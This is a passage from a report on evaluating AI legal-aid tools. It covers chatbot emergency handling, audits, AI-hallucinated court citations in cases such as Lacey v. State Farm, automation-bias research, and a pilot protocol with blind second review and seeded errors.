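The public descriptions of LIA, Bailey B and AVA leave out what each chatbot does in an emergency. The table gives the closest information available.

| User's situation | LIA | Bailey B | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Answers general questions on domestic violence and gives referrals; no emergency rule public | No rule public | Outside its subject; no emergency rule public |
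| Lockout within days | Explains eviction and appeals; no emergency rule public | Answers landlord and tenant questions; no emergency rule public | Outside its subject; no emergency rule public |
| Court date tomorrow | Explains how to prepare for court; no emergency rule public | No rule public | Explains probate procedure; no emergency rule public |

All three may have rules that their owners haven't described. But a wrong or incomplete answer does the most harm in these situations, and an organisation that wants the public to trust its chatbot should say how it handles them.

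The usual limits on which questions a chatbot answers can make matters worse. "I don't know" is a safe reply to a question about patents, but a terrible one to a woman who writes that her husband is outside the door. Emergencies can also reach a chatbot that covers only a narrow subject. Someone may tell AVA that her brother has changed the locks on their late mother's house, where she still lives. AVA would be following its rules if it told her that it answers only probate questions, but that reply would not help her get back into her home.

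An accurate answer can also overlook how urgent the person's problem is. Legal Aid cites court preparation as an example of what LIA does well, including guidance on dress, punctuality and etiquette. A tenant with a hearing at nine the next morning may need that guidance, but she first needs to know whether a lawyer can speak to her before then and, if not, what to ask the judge for.

For these messages, the chatbot should replace its usual answer with fixed text that a lawyer has approved and a phone number that someone is answering at that hour. The escalation rules for the housing hotline would mostly work here too, except that a website often can't transfer a user to a person or phone her back. It could ask whether she wants a call and whether her number is safe to call. *AI and Victim Services*, a guide from the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), warns that AI tools can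 bring serious safety and privacy risks for survivors. For instance, if a woman shares a tablet with her abuser, he may read the conversation.

Testers can measure whether the chatbot recognizes emergencies before it is released. They could write 50 emergency messages, many without obvious words such as "violence" or "eviction", and 50 that sound alarming but are not urgent, such as a question about a lockout that ended last year. A chatbot that missed any emergency would fail the test, while a false alarm would only lower its score.

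### What audits of past conversations find

An audit can catch faults that nobody thought to test. Porcaro and his students examined data from LIA's first six months and gave Legal Aid recommendations. Legal Aid let them publish the *Audit Report for Legal Information Assistant (LIA)* (Porcaro, 2025), the natural place to look for evidence on LIA's errors. Duke Law's article gives no figures from the report, but Legal Aid's board chair credits it with helping turn LIA from a minimal product into a more robust one.

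The article does give figures for another chatbot, which Nevada's courts offer to people with family law or probate cases. Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues' *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (2026) rated its answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. It rated about 46% "helpful and actionable", meaning that the answer was correct and gave the user a next step she could take, and 1% "harmful", meaning that the answer was wrong or misleading and might hurt someone who followed it.

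One per cent of 1,462 sessions is about 15. That rate is low, but it may leave out some of the worst failures. Suppose a woman writes that her husband hit her last night and asks how to file for divorce. The chatbot correctly lists the forms but does not mention her safety. As Duke Law describes the scale, this answer need not count as harmful, because nothing in it is wrong or misleading. The auditors did recommend that the chatbot get better at detecting high-risk situations and suggest specific help, such as calling 911 or child protective services. An organisation that copies the scale should rate missed emergencies separately.

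The Nevada figures also show why an organisation can learn little from a single accuracy rate. Thomson Reuters reports that the team behind another legal chatbot reached 99% accuracy in legal conversations. In Nevada, 99% of the chatbot's answers were not harmful, but fewer than half were both correct and gave the user something to do next.

Users can also rate each of LIA's answers from one to five stars and write comments. Legal Aid uses this feedback to find gaps in its documents. It has noticed that users often give high ratings when LIA replies kindly to messages such as "I'm overwhelmed during my case." Like the advisers' rating of Caddy, the stars probably measure satisfaction more than accuracy.

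Protecting users' privacy can make it harder to follow up on bad answers. Alaska's court keeps transcripts, which outside auditors may review, but tells users not to give their names. This protects users if somebody gains access to the transcripts, but if an auditor finds that AVA gave a dangerous answer, the court probably can't contact the person who received it. The court can only correct AVA for everyone else, so it helps to read conversations within days. Legal Aid's reviewers monitor sessions only "occasionally", according to its overview.

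All of this costs money, which funders may not expect. *Validating AI Through Evaluation* (2026), by the Duke team of Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, reports that funders and partners are putting enormous pressure on legal information sites to adopt AI, while checking its quality remains a critical challenge.

### A trial that counts homelessness

Even a perfect audit of a chatbot's conversations can show that a tenant got the right form, but not whether she filed it or kept her home. The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British research organisation, is trying to measure these outcomes for a chatbot that gives people personal housing advice before they reach a crisis. The chatbot assesses the user's situation, suggests what to do and drafts letters to landlords or the council. It uses only trusted sources, including government guidance and material from Citizens Advice and the housing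 charity Shelter.

The Centre is running a government-funded randomised trial, as Arundel explains in *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (2025). In such a trial, chance decides who is offered the chatbot, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The outcome is "homelessness duties owed", the number of times a council becomes legally obliged to help someone who is homeless or likely to become so. Arundel's October 2025 announcement does not report any results, the number of participants, the length of follow-up or what the comparison group receives.

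The trial could show that a chatbot with accurate answers changes nothing, perhaps because tenants read its advice but are too frightened to write to the landlord. It could also show that a chatbot with some bad answers reduces homelessness overall. Checking answers or asking people whether a tool helped can't show either result. Arundel cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, when they had taken 19% longer.

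The number of duties that councils owe can mislead as an outcome measure, because a duty is a sign of trouble but also a form of help. A good chatbot might tell someone who is about to lose her home to apply to the council, and draft the letter for her. The council would then owe her a duty that it might never have recognised otherwise, and this would count against the chatbot even though it had helped her. The number of duties would fall if a bad chatbot wrongly convinced her that she doesn't qualify. The Centre could guard against this by also following up with people in both groups some months later to ask where they are living.

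People in the comparison group may also use AI. In a survey of 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, one in six had used an AI chatbot to discuss it or draft complaints, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). Housing was one of the common subjects, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. If people without the Centre's chatbot use ChatGPT, the trial will compare the specialised tool with what people would do anyway. That is close to the comparison Porcaro wants, between an AI tool and all the other help an organisation could offer.

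A trial like this has to be large. Suppose councils would owe a duty to 10% of the comparison group within a year, and the chatbot cuts this to 8% among people who use it. If everyone offered the chatbot uses it, the Centre needs about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only half use it, the rate in the group offered it falls to 9%, and the Centre needs about 13,500 people in each group.

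A chatbot can seriously harm some people even when the average result is good. In a group of 3,200, a fall from 10% to 8% means 64 fewer people to whom a council owes a duty. The result would be the same if the chatbot had helped 74 people avoid that situation but put ten others in it by giving them a wrong deadline. The trial would still be counted as a success, and only someone who read the conversations could find out what the chatbot had told those ten people.

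## What lawyers miss when they check AI work

Users of a public chatbot get answers that no lawyer has read, but AI errors can also get past lawyers. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal insurance case in California, lawyers from two firms worked on a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong because of faulty research from AI tools. Volunteers from one of the firms, K&L Gates, compare the North Carolina chatbot's answers with their sources, but apparently nobody at either firm did the same for the AI research in the brief.

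### How the citations got past three lawyers

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing State Farm over its handling of an insurance claim, and wanted documents that the insurer said were privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle part of the case. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for further briefs. His sanctions order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), includes sworn statements from three of Lacey's lawyers, so readers can trace the citations from one lawyer to the next.

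Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial and had no time to write the brief, so he sent his colleagues an outline. He had researched it with two AI products for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI, and with Google's Gemini. He could not say afterwards whether a tool had invented the errors or he had copied something wrongly, though Wilner attributed them to AI.

| Date | Step | What the lawyers assumed |
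|---|---|---|
| 9–10 April | Copeland emails the outline to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at K&L Gates without mentioning AI | Copeland: whoever drafts the brief will check the citations |
| 11 April | Vahedy drafts the brief and verifies the cases he found himself | Vahedy: somebody has already checked Copeland's citations |
| 12 April | Keech, a partner, comments on the argument | Keech: citations from Copeland are reliable |
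| 13 April | Copeland's firm takes over finalising and filing | Keech: this will include a citation check |
| 14 April | Ellis George files the brief | Copeland: the citation check has happened |

Everyone thought the check was somebody else's job. Each assumption was understandable on its own, because Vahedy had worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and Keech had worked with Copeland for years.

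Wilner read the brief, found it persuasive or at least intriguing, and looked up the cases. One did not exist, and another did not contain a long quotation that the brief attributed to it. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock that afternoon. Copeland sent replacements for those two citations, Vahedy confirmed the new wording, and they filed a revised brief about two hours later. Keech had been confident that the problem was limited to the two citations Wilner mentioned. The revised brief corrected only those errors and still contained about half a dozen others.

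Wilner called it "a collective debacle". He struck out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 ($26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's costs), but did not penalise any lawyer individually. Lacey did not have to pay any of the money, but he refused her request for the documents because of a mistake she could not have noticed.

A check just before filing would have stopped the brief. One named person would look up every citation in the final version, and nobody could file until all of them matched. At three minutes each, 27 citations would take 81 minutes. Checking the outline when it reached K&L Gates would have been quicker but would not have covered later changes, and on the day of filing Copeland's assistant noticed that the team was working from several drafts.

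K&L Gates already barred its lawyers from using any AI tool until they had been trained on it, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access to one. But this policy could not keep out AI research from another firm. A legal aid office that accepts drafts from volunteers or partner firms has the same problem. It should check every citation, whatever its source, because a rule that applies only to AI work depends on someone disclosing that AI was used.

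After Wilner demanded an explanation, all three lawyers went through the citations one by one. Copeland wrote that he had compared his findings with his colleagues', and the three lists are nearly identical, including their mistakes. All three give page 477 for a passage that Wilner had found on page 483, and place an Ohio decision, *Boone v. Vanliner*, in volume 9 of its series instead of volume 91. These mistakes are trivial, but they suggest that three lawyers can sign off on work without making three independent checks. Three reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together miss one in eight if they worked independently, but half if two of them copied the first.

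### A detailed policy at Sullivan & Cromwell

In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. His letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), is unusually useful because it describes both the firm's policy and the errors its lawyers missed despite that policy.

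The firm's AI policy was more detailed than most legal aid offices could manage. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished them. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing citations, however they were produced. Dietderich admitted that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had then missed the errors, which the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner noticed.

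The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, but some of those errors were at least partly human, and the list does not separate them. It also corrects five other documents in the case, whose errors Dietderich did not believe AI caused. A review that looked only for AI errors would have missed many mistakes.

It is unclear whether the reviewer skipped the citations or checked them and missed the problems. The firm declined to comment when Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported the apology. How to prevent the same failure depends on which happened. If the reviewer skipped the check, the firm needs to prevent filing until someone has done it. If the reviewer checked badly, the firm needs to give reviewers more time, better instructions or a second reader.

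A training record shows only that a lawyer has heard she must check citations. A log of who opened each case, when, and whether the case supported the sentence citing it would be better evidence that she checked them. But people can still sign for checks they never made. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces a New York decision about a lawyer who swore that she had manually compared her citations with legal databases. The judge found this obviously false, because a manual check would have exposed the fake citations instantly, and fined her $2,500.

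The Sullivan & Cromwell motion does not prove that such policies are useless, since nobody outside the firm knows how many invented citations its lawyers removed from other documents because of their training.

### What 2,184 court decisions leave out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which courts discuss AI hallucinations. It had 1,398 entries in early May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to an analysis by the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

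These figures don't measure how badly lawyers check AI work, because nobody knows how many court papers lawyers wrote with AI. If the 587 American entries came from 100,000 such papers, about 0.6% led to a decision in the database, but if there were ten million papers, about 0.006% did. The rise could reflect worse checking, more use of AI, or judges and opponents who now know what to look for. Some entries are only warnings, and a few concern suspected AI use that nobody confirmed. The database is also crowd-sourced, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so it depends partly on people reporting cases.

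The database also cannot show what share of fake cases lawyers catch, because it omits those removed before filing and those nobody notices. The ABA Journal describes a custody dispute over a dog in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing, then cited them in his proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The fake cases came to light only because of an appeal. An organisation therefore cannot rely on the other side to find what its own reviewers miss.

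The types of error in the database are also probably unrepresentative. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A judge can find all of these by checking the citations. If a lawyer approves an AI draft that omits her client's best defence, there is no citation for the judge to check. Wrong advice in a letter, or a wrongful refusal at intake, would usually not reach a judge.

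### Two studies that did not measure a catch rate

Researchers can't measure what share of an AI's errors lawyers catch unless they know which errors were in its output before anyone checked it. Neither of the two best-known studies of AI in legal work provides this information.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The students completed six tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. For each task, they used o1-preview (a general model from OpenAI), Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources) or no AI.

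Both tools, which are now well out of date, improved the quality of the work overall. They also increased productivity, which combines quality with time, in five of the six tasks. The significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

The results on errors were less reassuring. Some students who used o1-preview handed in work with hallucinations, whereas those who used Vincent AI had about as many as students who used no AI. But the researchers counted only the hallucinations left in the finished work, after any checking by the students. If ten invented cases remained, the tool might have invented ten and the students caught none, or it might have invented 100 and the students caught 90. Vincent AI may have done better because it invented less, because its links made checking easier, or both.

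The trial also shows why an organisation should not judge safety by a quality score. A student's letter can earn more marks for its structure and argument and still cite a case that does not exist, so the pass-or-fail conditions should include a check for hallucinations.

Chien and Kim (2024), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, studied people much closer to the staff in these pilots, but their study is now mainly of historical interest. They gave 91 legal aid professionals access to paid AI tools for up to two months. They randomised only whether participants also received a "concierge" service, with support such as office hours and examples of how colleagues used the tools.

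About 90% of participants said they were more productive, and 75% planned to keep using the tools. Those with the extra help reported better results, which is a good reason to support staff during a pilot. But these are all self-reports, like those of Caddy's advisers. Everyone also had AI, so the random assignment cannot show what AI itself changed. The study did not measure how many errors the tools made, what share of them participants caught, or what happened to clients.

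### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Public evidence on how often lawyers catch AI errors therefore seems limited. Medical researchers have tested reviewers more directly, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

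| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column is close to a catch rate. Experience helped a lot, but when given wrong advice, even the very experienced radiologists followed it or made some other mistake more than half the time. An eviction lawyer who caught 46% of errors would be far below the 83% needed to make the less accurate tool safer. Three of these radiologists working independently would catch about 84% between them, but this estimate is optimistic because all three would see the same misleading suggestion.

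Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered, and the other received it with deliberate errors in three of the six answers. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, their scores probably fell further on the three cases with errors. The study was small, but its result fits the experience of Sullivan & Cromwell, where hallucinations reached a judge despite training on them.

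Doctors and lawyers do different work, so it would be wrong to apply these percentages to a legal aid office. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but a radiologist has no database with the right answer for an X-ray. A lawyer who opens every citation should therefore catch nearly all the invented ones. The comparison is closer for matters of judgment, such as whether a draft uses the right defence.

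### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can reduce over-reliance by reaching their own view first. A housing lawyer could read the summons and the interview notes, write down the deadline and the defences she expects, and only then open the draft. This should help most with omissions, because she can easily spot a defence that is on her list but not in the draft. The advisers who reviewed the Money Advice Trust's letters had a similar advantage, since they had given the advice themselves.

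Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 people who made decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people the suggestion with an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. A tired supervisor with advisers waiting may benefit less.

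Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A lawyer who has already decided that a notice is valid may likewise dismiss a correct warning from the tool. If her conclusion differs from the AI's on anything that could decide the case, an escalation rule should send the question to a second lawyer.

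The other drawback is time. If a lawyer has to do the whole analysis herself before she reads the draft, the AI saves her little more than typing. Noting only the client's requests, the deadline and the likely defences might take three minutes for a routine letter. That seems worthwhile, though it probably isn't for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice.

### Checking sources one by one

Opening every source is the most obvious remedy for bad citations, and *Lacey* shows that it can work. Wilner found the first two errors by looking up cases, and the lawyers later found the rest in a full check. The task also has a clear end, unlike a general instruction to "review carefully".

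Reviewers need to read the cited cases, because a citation can be real and still be wrong. Lacey's lawyers replaced the nonexistent case with an Arizona Supreme Court decision but kept the original sentence, which was about the attitude of California courts. Someone who only confirmed that the new case existed would have approved it. In the analysis of 3,609 errors, an existence check alone would have caught the 53% that were invented citations but could have missed most of the others.

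Tools that retrieve real sources still need this check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tests used earlier versions of the products, so current rates may be lower, but a link beside a sentence can still make it look already confirmed.

Reading a case to see whether it supports the point takes much longer than confirming that it exists. If confirming takes one minute and reading takes ten, a lawyer checking a brief with 27 citations needs 27 minutes to confirm the cases and four and a half hours to read them. Software can do much of the confirming, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. The office's lawyers can then spend their time on the citations that matter most to the argument. This is a compromise, because a citation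 they haven't checked against the case can still mislead a court.

A source check also covers only the version of the draft that the reviewer saw. The Straits Times describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in the filing, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The reviewer should recheck any passage that is changed after the review, particularly if AI made the change.

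Source checks also cannot find omissions, so a lawyer still has to consider what the draft leaves out.

### Limiting workload

Reviewers miss more when they have to hurry. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read abdominal scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. They made major misses on about 10% of scans at normal speed and 27% at the faster one. Five radiologists are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but lawyers probably also miss more when they hurry.

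It is less clear that reviewers get worse the longer they work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested this in a trial with more than a million women in England's breast screening programme, where two people read each woman's X-rays in batches. In half of the batches, the second reader read the X-rays in the opposite order, so that the two readers would be most tired when reading different women's X-rays. This made no real difference to how many cancers they found. Limiting how many drafts a lawyer checks per day may therefore help less than giving each draft enough time.

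Reviewers may also miss errors because they are rare, a problem that shorter shifts may not solve. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a legal draft is a different task, but the result supports the worry that reviewers become less watchful as a tool improves and its errors become rarer. An office can partly counter this by seeding drafts with errors, so that reviewers meet mistakes more often.

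Any limit also creates a queue unless the office has spare reviewers. Citizens Advice had the same problem before Caddy. The office should decide before the pilot starts whether to slow the tool down or give routine letters a lighter check so that court papers get the full one.

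## How to test a review protocol during a pilot

Very little evidence exists on how many AI errors lawyers catch, so each office has to measure its own reviewers. Few organisations seem to have done this. Holli Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in the UK justice system for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research. Only seven had a public evaluation, according to Sargeant's shorter policy brief. Policymakers and judges treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but none of the UK evaluations she found had tested whether it works.

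The Home Office looked into over-reliance in its pilot of AI for asylum cases by interviewing staff. None of those who used the AI's case summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. Interviews can't establish whether they relied on the summaries too much, because a reviewer who has missed an error usually doesn't know it.

*Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), guidance for UK government departments, recommends focusing tests on the assumptions that matter most to a project and have the weakest evidence. In a pilot of legal AI, one such assumption is that reviewers will catch harmful errors.

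Suppose a legal aid office wants to pilot a tool that takes a tenant's account by phone and drafts a letter for her. The table gives a possible plan. All numbers for this office, here and below, are illustrative.

| Stage | What clients receive | What the office measures | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Letters that staff write as usual | Errors, delays and outcomes without AI | 200 past letters |
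| Shadow run | Letters that staff write as usual | Share of AI drafts with a harmful error | 200 AI drafts |
| Full review | AI drafts that a lawyer has approved or corrected | Incidents, handoffs and time spent | 1,000 AI drafts |
| Blind second review, during full review | The same letters | Errors that the first lawyer missed | 200 of the 1,000 drafts |
| Seeded errors, during full review | Nothing, because the clients are fictional | Catch rate | 40 drafts with a planted error |
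| Decision | Depends on the results | Whether to stop, continue or relax review | |

### The service without AI, and the shadow run

HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises public bodies to collect a baseline before they introduce a tool and to describe exactly what they are comparing it with. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the UK government team that helped develop Caddy asks whether that comparison should be with an expert or an average worker. The team also points out that if evaluators treat human work as 100% correct, no tool can outperform it.

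The office should also check its own letters for mistakes. Its lawyers review 200 letters from the past year and find a harmful error in six, or 3%. They also record how long each client waited, how many hours staff spent, and how many people asked for help and never got a letter. The last figure matters because a tool that makes some errors may still help people who now get nothing.

In the shadow run, staff write each letter before they see the AI's draft, so they don't copy from it. Two lawyers then compare the AI's drafts with the clients' files and find a harmful error in 20 of the 200, or 10%. This measures the tool, but it is weak evidence of how well the reviewers would do in live use, because they know that nobody will send these drafts and have no reason to hurry.

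Developers will want to fix faults immediately. If the supplier changes the model after 120 of 200 drafts, the office can't simply combine the results, because the last 80 come from a different version. i.AI suggests testing a "frozen snapshot" of a tool while its developers work on a separate live version. If the office can't wait until the test ends for a fix, it should at least document every change, as Voisey and colleagues did.

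### A second lawyer who doesn't know the first one's decision

During full review, a lawyer approves, corrects or rejects each of the 1,000 drafts. After she has signed, software picks 200 of the drafts at random. A second lawyer then reads the original AI versions with the clients' files, without seeing the first lawyer's changes. If the second lawyer saw the corrected letters, she might assume that the first had already found the problems, much as the lawyers in *Lacey* relied on each other.

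HM Treasury uses a similar method in an invented example about civil servants who write briefing notes with AI. An independent expert scores a random selection of notes without knowing which ones involved AI. The notes written with AI score 80% on average and the others 81%. A few dangerous mistakes could barely change these averages, so it helps that the evaluators also look for false statements in the AI's output and check whether any ended up in the finished notes, which comes close to measuring a catch rate.

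At the legal aid office, the first lawyer corrected 17 harmful errors in the 200 drafts. The second lawyer found 16, including 14 that the first had corrected. The first lawyer therefore caught 14 of the 16 errors her colleague found, or 88%. If the two lawyers' misses are independent of each other, the office can also estimate the total number of errors:

total errors ≈ 17 × 16 ÷ 14 ≈ 19

The lawyers found 19 omissions between them (17 + 16 − 14), so this estimate suggests that they missed almost none. But their misses probably aren't independent, because they read the same file and may both overlook the same missing defence. If five more omissions escaped both of them, the first lawyer caught only 17 of 24, or 71%, and the comparison would not show this.

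The two lawyers will also disagree about which errors are harmful, as the reviewers of the Stanford eviction notices disagreed about defects. A senior lawyer should resolve these disagreements without knowing who took which view.

The second lawyer is reading real clients' letters, and her colleague missed two of the errors she found. Protecting the client matters more than the quality of the test, so the office should hold each sampled letter until she has finished, unless a deadline makes that impossible, and she should report a harmful error at once.

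Software may not be able to score the drafts reliably, though it would cost less than human reviewers. In a study by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, staff rated AI definitions of financial terms, with two people for each combination of model and prompt. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful relationship between the total human score and automated measures of readability or of similarity to a reference definition, although similarity had a modest association with accuracy. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but the difficulty was partly in the scoring, which several staff found hard to do consistently even on this simple task.

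### Planting errors without endangering a client

When the office seeds errors, it knows how many there are to find, including omissions that two good lawyers might both miss. It should never plant one in a real client's letter, even if somebody plans to remove it after the review, because that person may be off sick or the reviewer may approve the letter and send it straight away.

To test the protocol, the office invents clients and gives each a full file with a call transcript, a tenancy agreement and any notices. A test manager who does no reviewing keeps the list of fictional files. Software blocks anyone from emailing, printing or filing a letter from these files, and every address and phone number in them belongs to the office. Each week the test manager counts the files that went out and those that came back. She also keeps the fictional files out of the conflict records, where an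 invented landlord might share a name with a real one, and out of the figures for funders.

The 40 drafts with errors go into the reviewers' normal queue over several weeks, along with 20 fictional drafts that have no harmful error. Because the queue includes these sound drafts, a reviewer who recognises a fictional client can't assume that the letter contains a mistake. The sound drafts also show how often reviewers "correct" something that was right.

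Staff should know that tests will happen during the pilot, but not when. The office should use the results to improve the protocol, not to discipline anyone. If a lawyer's job depended on her score, her colleagues would soon warn her about the fictional clients. Individual scores also mean little, because a lawyer who catches eight of ten seeded errors could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%.

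Before the pilot starts, the office should budget about 73 hours for these tests, or two weeks of one lawyer's work. At ten minutes a draft, the blind second review takes 33 hours and reviewing the fictional drafts takes ten. Writing the fictional files takes another 30 hours if each one takes half an hour.

### What 34 catches out of 40 can show

The reviewers catch 34 of the 40 seeded errors, or 85%. If the rate from the shadow run holds, the 1,000 drafts contain about 100 harmful errors. If the reviewers catch the same share of these, they will miss about 15.

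Forty errors make a small test, though, and with another 40 the reviewers might have caught 31 or 37. The Wilson interval gives a range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. To calculate it, the office pulls the observed rate slightly towards 50%, then adds and subtracts a margin that shrinks as the number of seeded errors grows. In symbols:

interval = (p + z²/(2n) ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

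Here p is the observed catch rate (0.85), n is the number of seeded errors (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many offices ran such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. With these numbers:

interval = (0.898 ± 0.121) ÷ 1.096 ≈ 71% to 93%

Reviewers would miss seven of the 100 errors at a catch rate of 93%, and 29 at a rate of 71%. The office should report "15 missed errors, with a range of about 7 to 29", because a manager who sees only the 15 may think the test was more precise than it was.

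Even this range assumes that exactly 100 of the drafts are bad. The shadow run found 20 errors in 200 drafts, and the same formula gives an error rate between about 7% and 15%. Combining the best ends of both ranges gives about five escaped errors, and combining the worst ends gives about 43. The true rates are unlikely to both be at their extremes, but the office can't rule out more than 29 escaped errors.

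Seeding four times as many errors would only cut the interval's width roughly in half. If the office planted 160 and reviewers again caught 85%, the interval would be about 79% to 90%. Even reviewers who catch all 40 could have a true catch rate of 91%.

The types of error matter as well. The office planted ten errors of each type below, but the tool makes some types much more often than others.

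| Type of error | Seeded | Caught | Share of real errors in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Fact the client never gave | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Wrong legal rule | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Missing request or defence | 10 | 6 | 50% |

Weighting each catch rate by how common the error really is gives

(0.1 × 100%) + (0.2 × 90%) + (0.2 × 90%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 76%

The office should then expect 24 escaped errors instead of 15. It could avoid this correction by planting each type of error in proportion to how often it occurs, but the test would include only four wrong deadlines, too few to judge how well reviewers catch them.

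Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Someone who plants a wrong date may change it in one paragraph but not the next, so the letter contradicts itself. An AI that misreads the notice may repeat the wrong date throughout and build a sensible argument on it. People also tend to plant the kinds of errors they already know about. Reviewers who have heard about the test may read more carefully than they will six months later.

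The best way to create seeded errors is to collect real ones from the shadow run and rebuild them around fictional clients. After the test, the office can ask reviewers which files they suspected were test files and recalculate the catch rate without them. If the blind second review gives a lower catch rate than the seeded-error test, the office should plan on the lower rate.

### Consent and confidentiality

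A client gets no benefit from a shadow run, but the tool still receives her information. If the office would need her consent to use the tool for her letter, it also needs consent for the shadow run. Before the live stage, it could tell her:

> We are testing software that helps us draft letters. It will process what you tell us. A lawyer will read your letter before we send it. You can say no, and we will still help you.

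Clients must be able to decline an AI-drafted letter in practice. If AI-drafted letters take two days and staff letters take three weeks, a tenant facing eviction doesn't have much of a choice. The office should move urgent clients who decline AI drafts to the front of the queue for staff letters.

Second reviewers from the office already have a duty to keep clients' information confidential. A volunteer from a law firm would need a conflict check and written confidentiality terms before reading any file. The duty continues after a case ends, so the office can't copy an old file for a seeded test and change only the name. Anyone who reads the local paper may recognise a tenant whose ceiling collapsed on her baby's cot. It is safer to reuse only the AI's mistake and invent the facts of the case.

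### When nobody finds a serious error

If the second lawyers eventually check 300 letters and find no serious error, that only limits how high the true rate of serious errors could be, as with a clean sample of 50 documents at a firm like Garfield.

The rule of three gives this limit without a calculator:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent checks

If the true rate were at this limit, there would be about a 5% chance of a clean result. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean letters, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the AI recognises the emergency in all of 30 test calls, the limit is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, so an office that gets 200 emergency calls a year could still miss up to about 20.

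The checks have to be independent. Thirty calls in which volunteers read out the same three scripts are closer to three checks than to 30. The rule also requires the checker to recognise every serious error. If she catches only 85%, her 300 checks count as about 255, and the limit rises to 1.2%.

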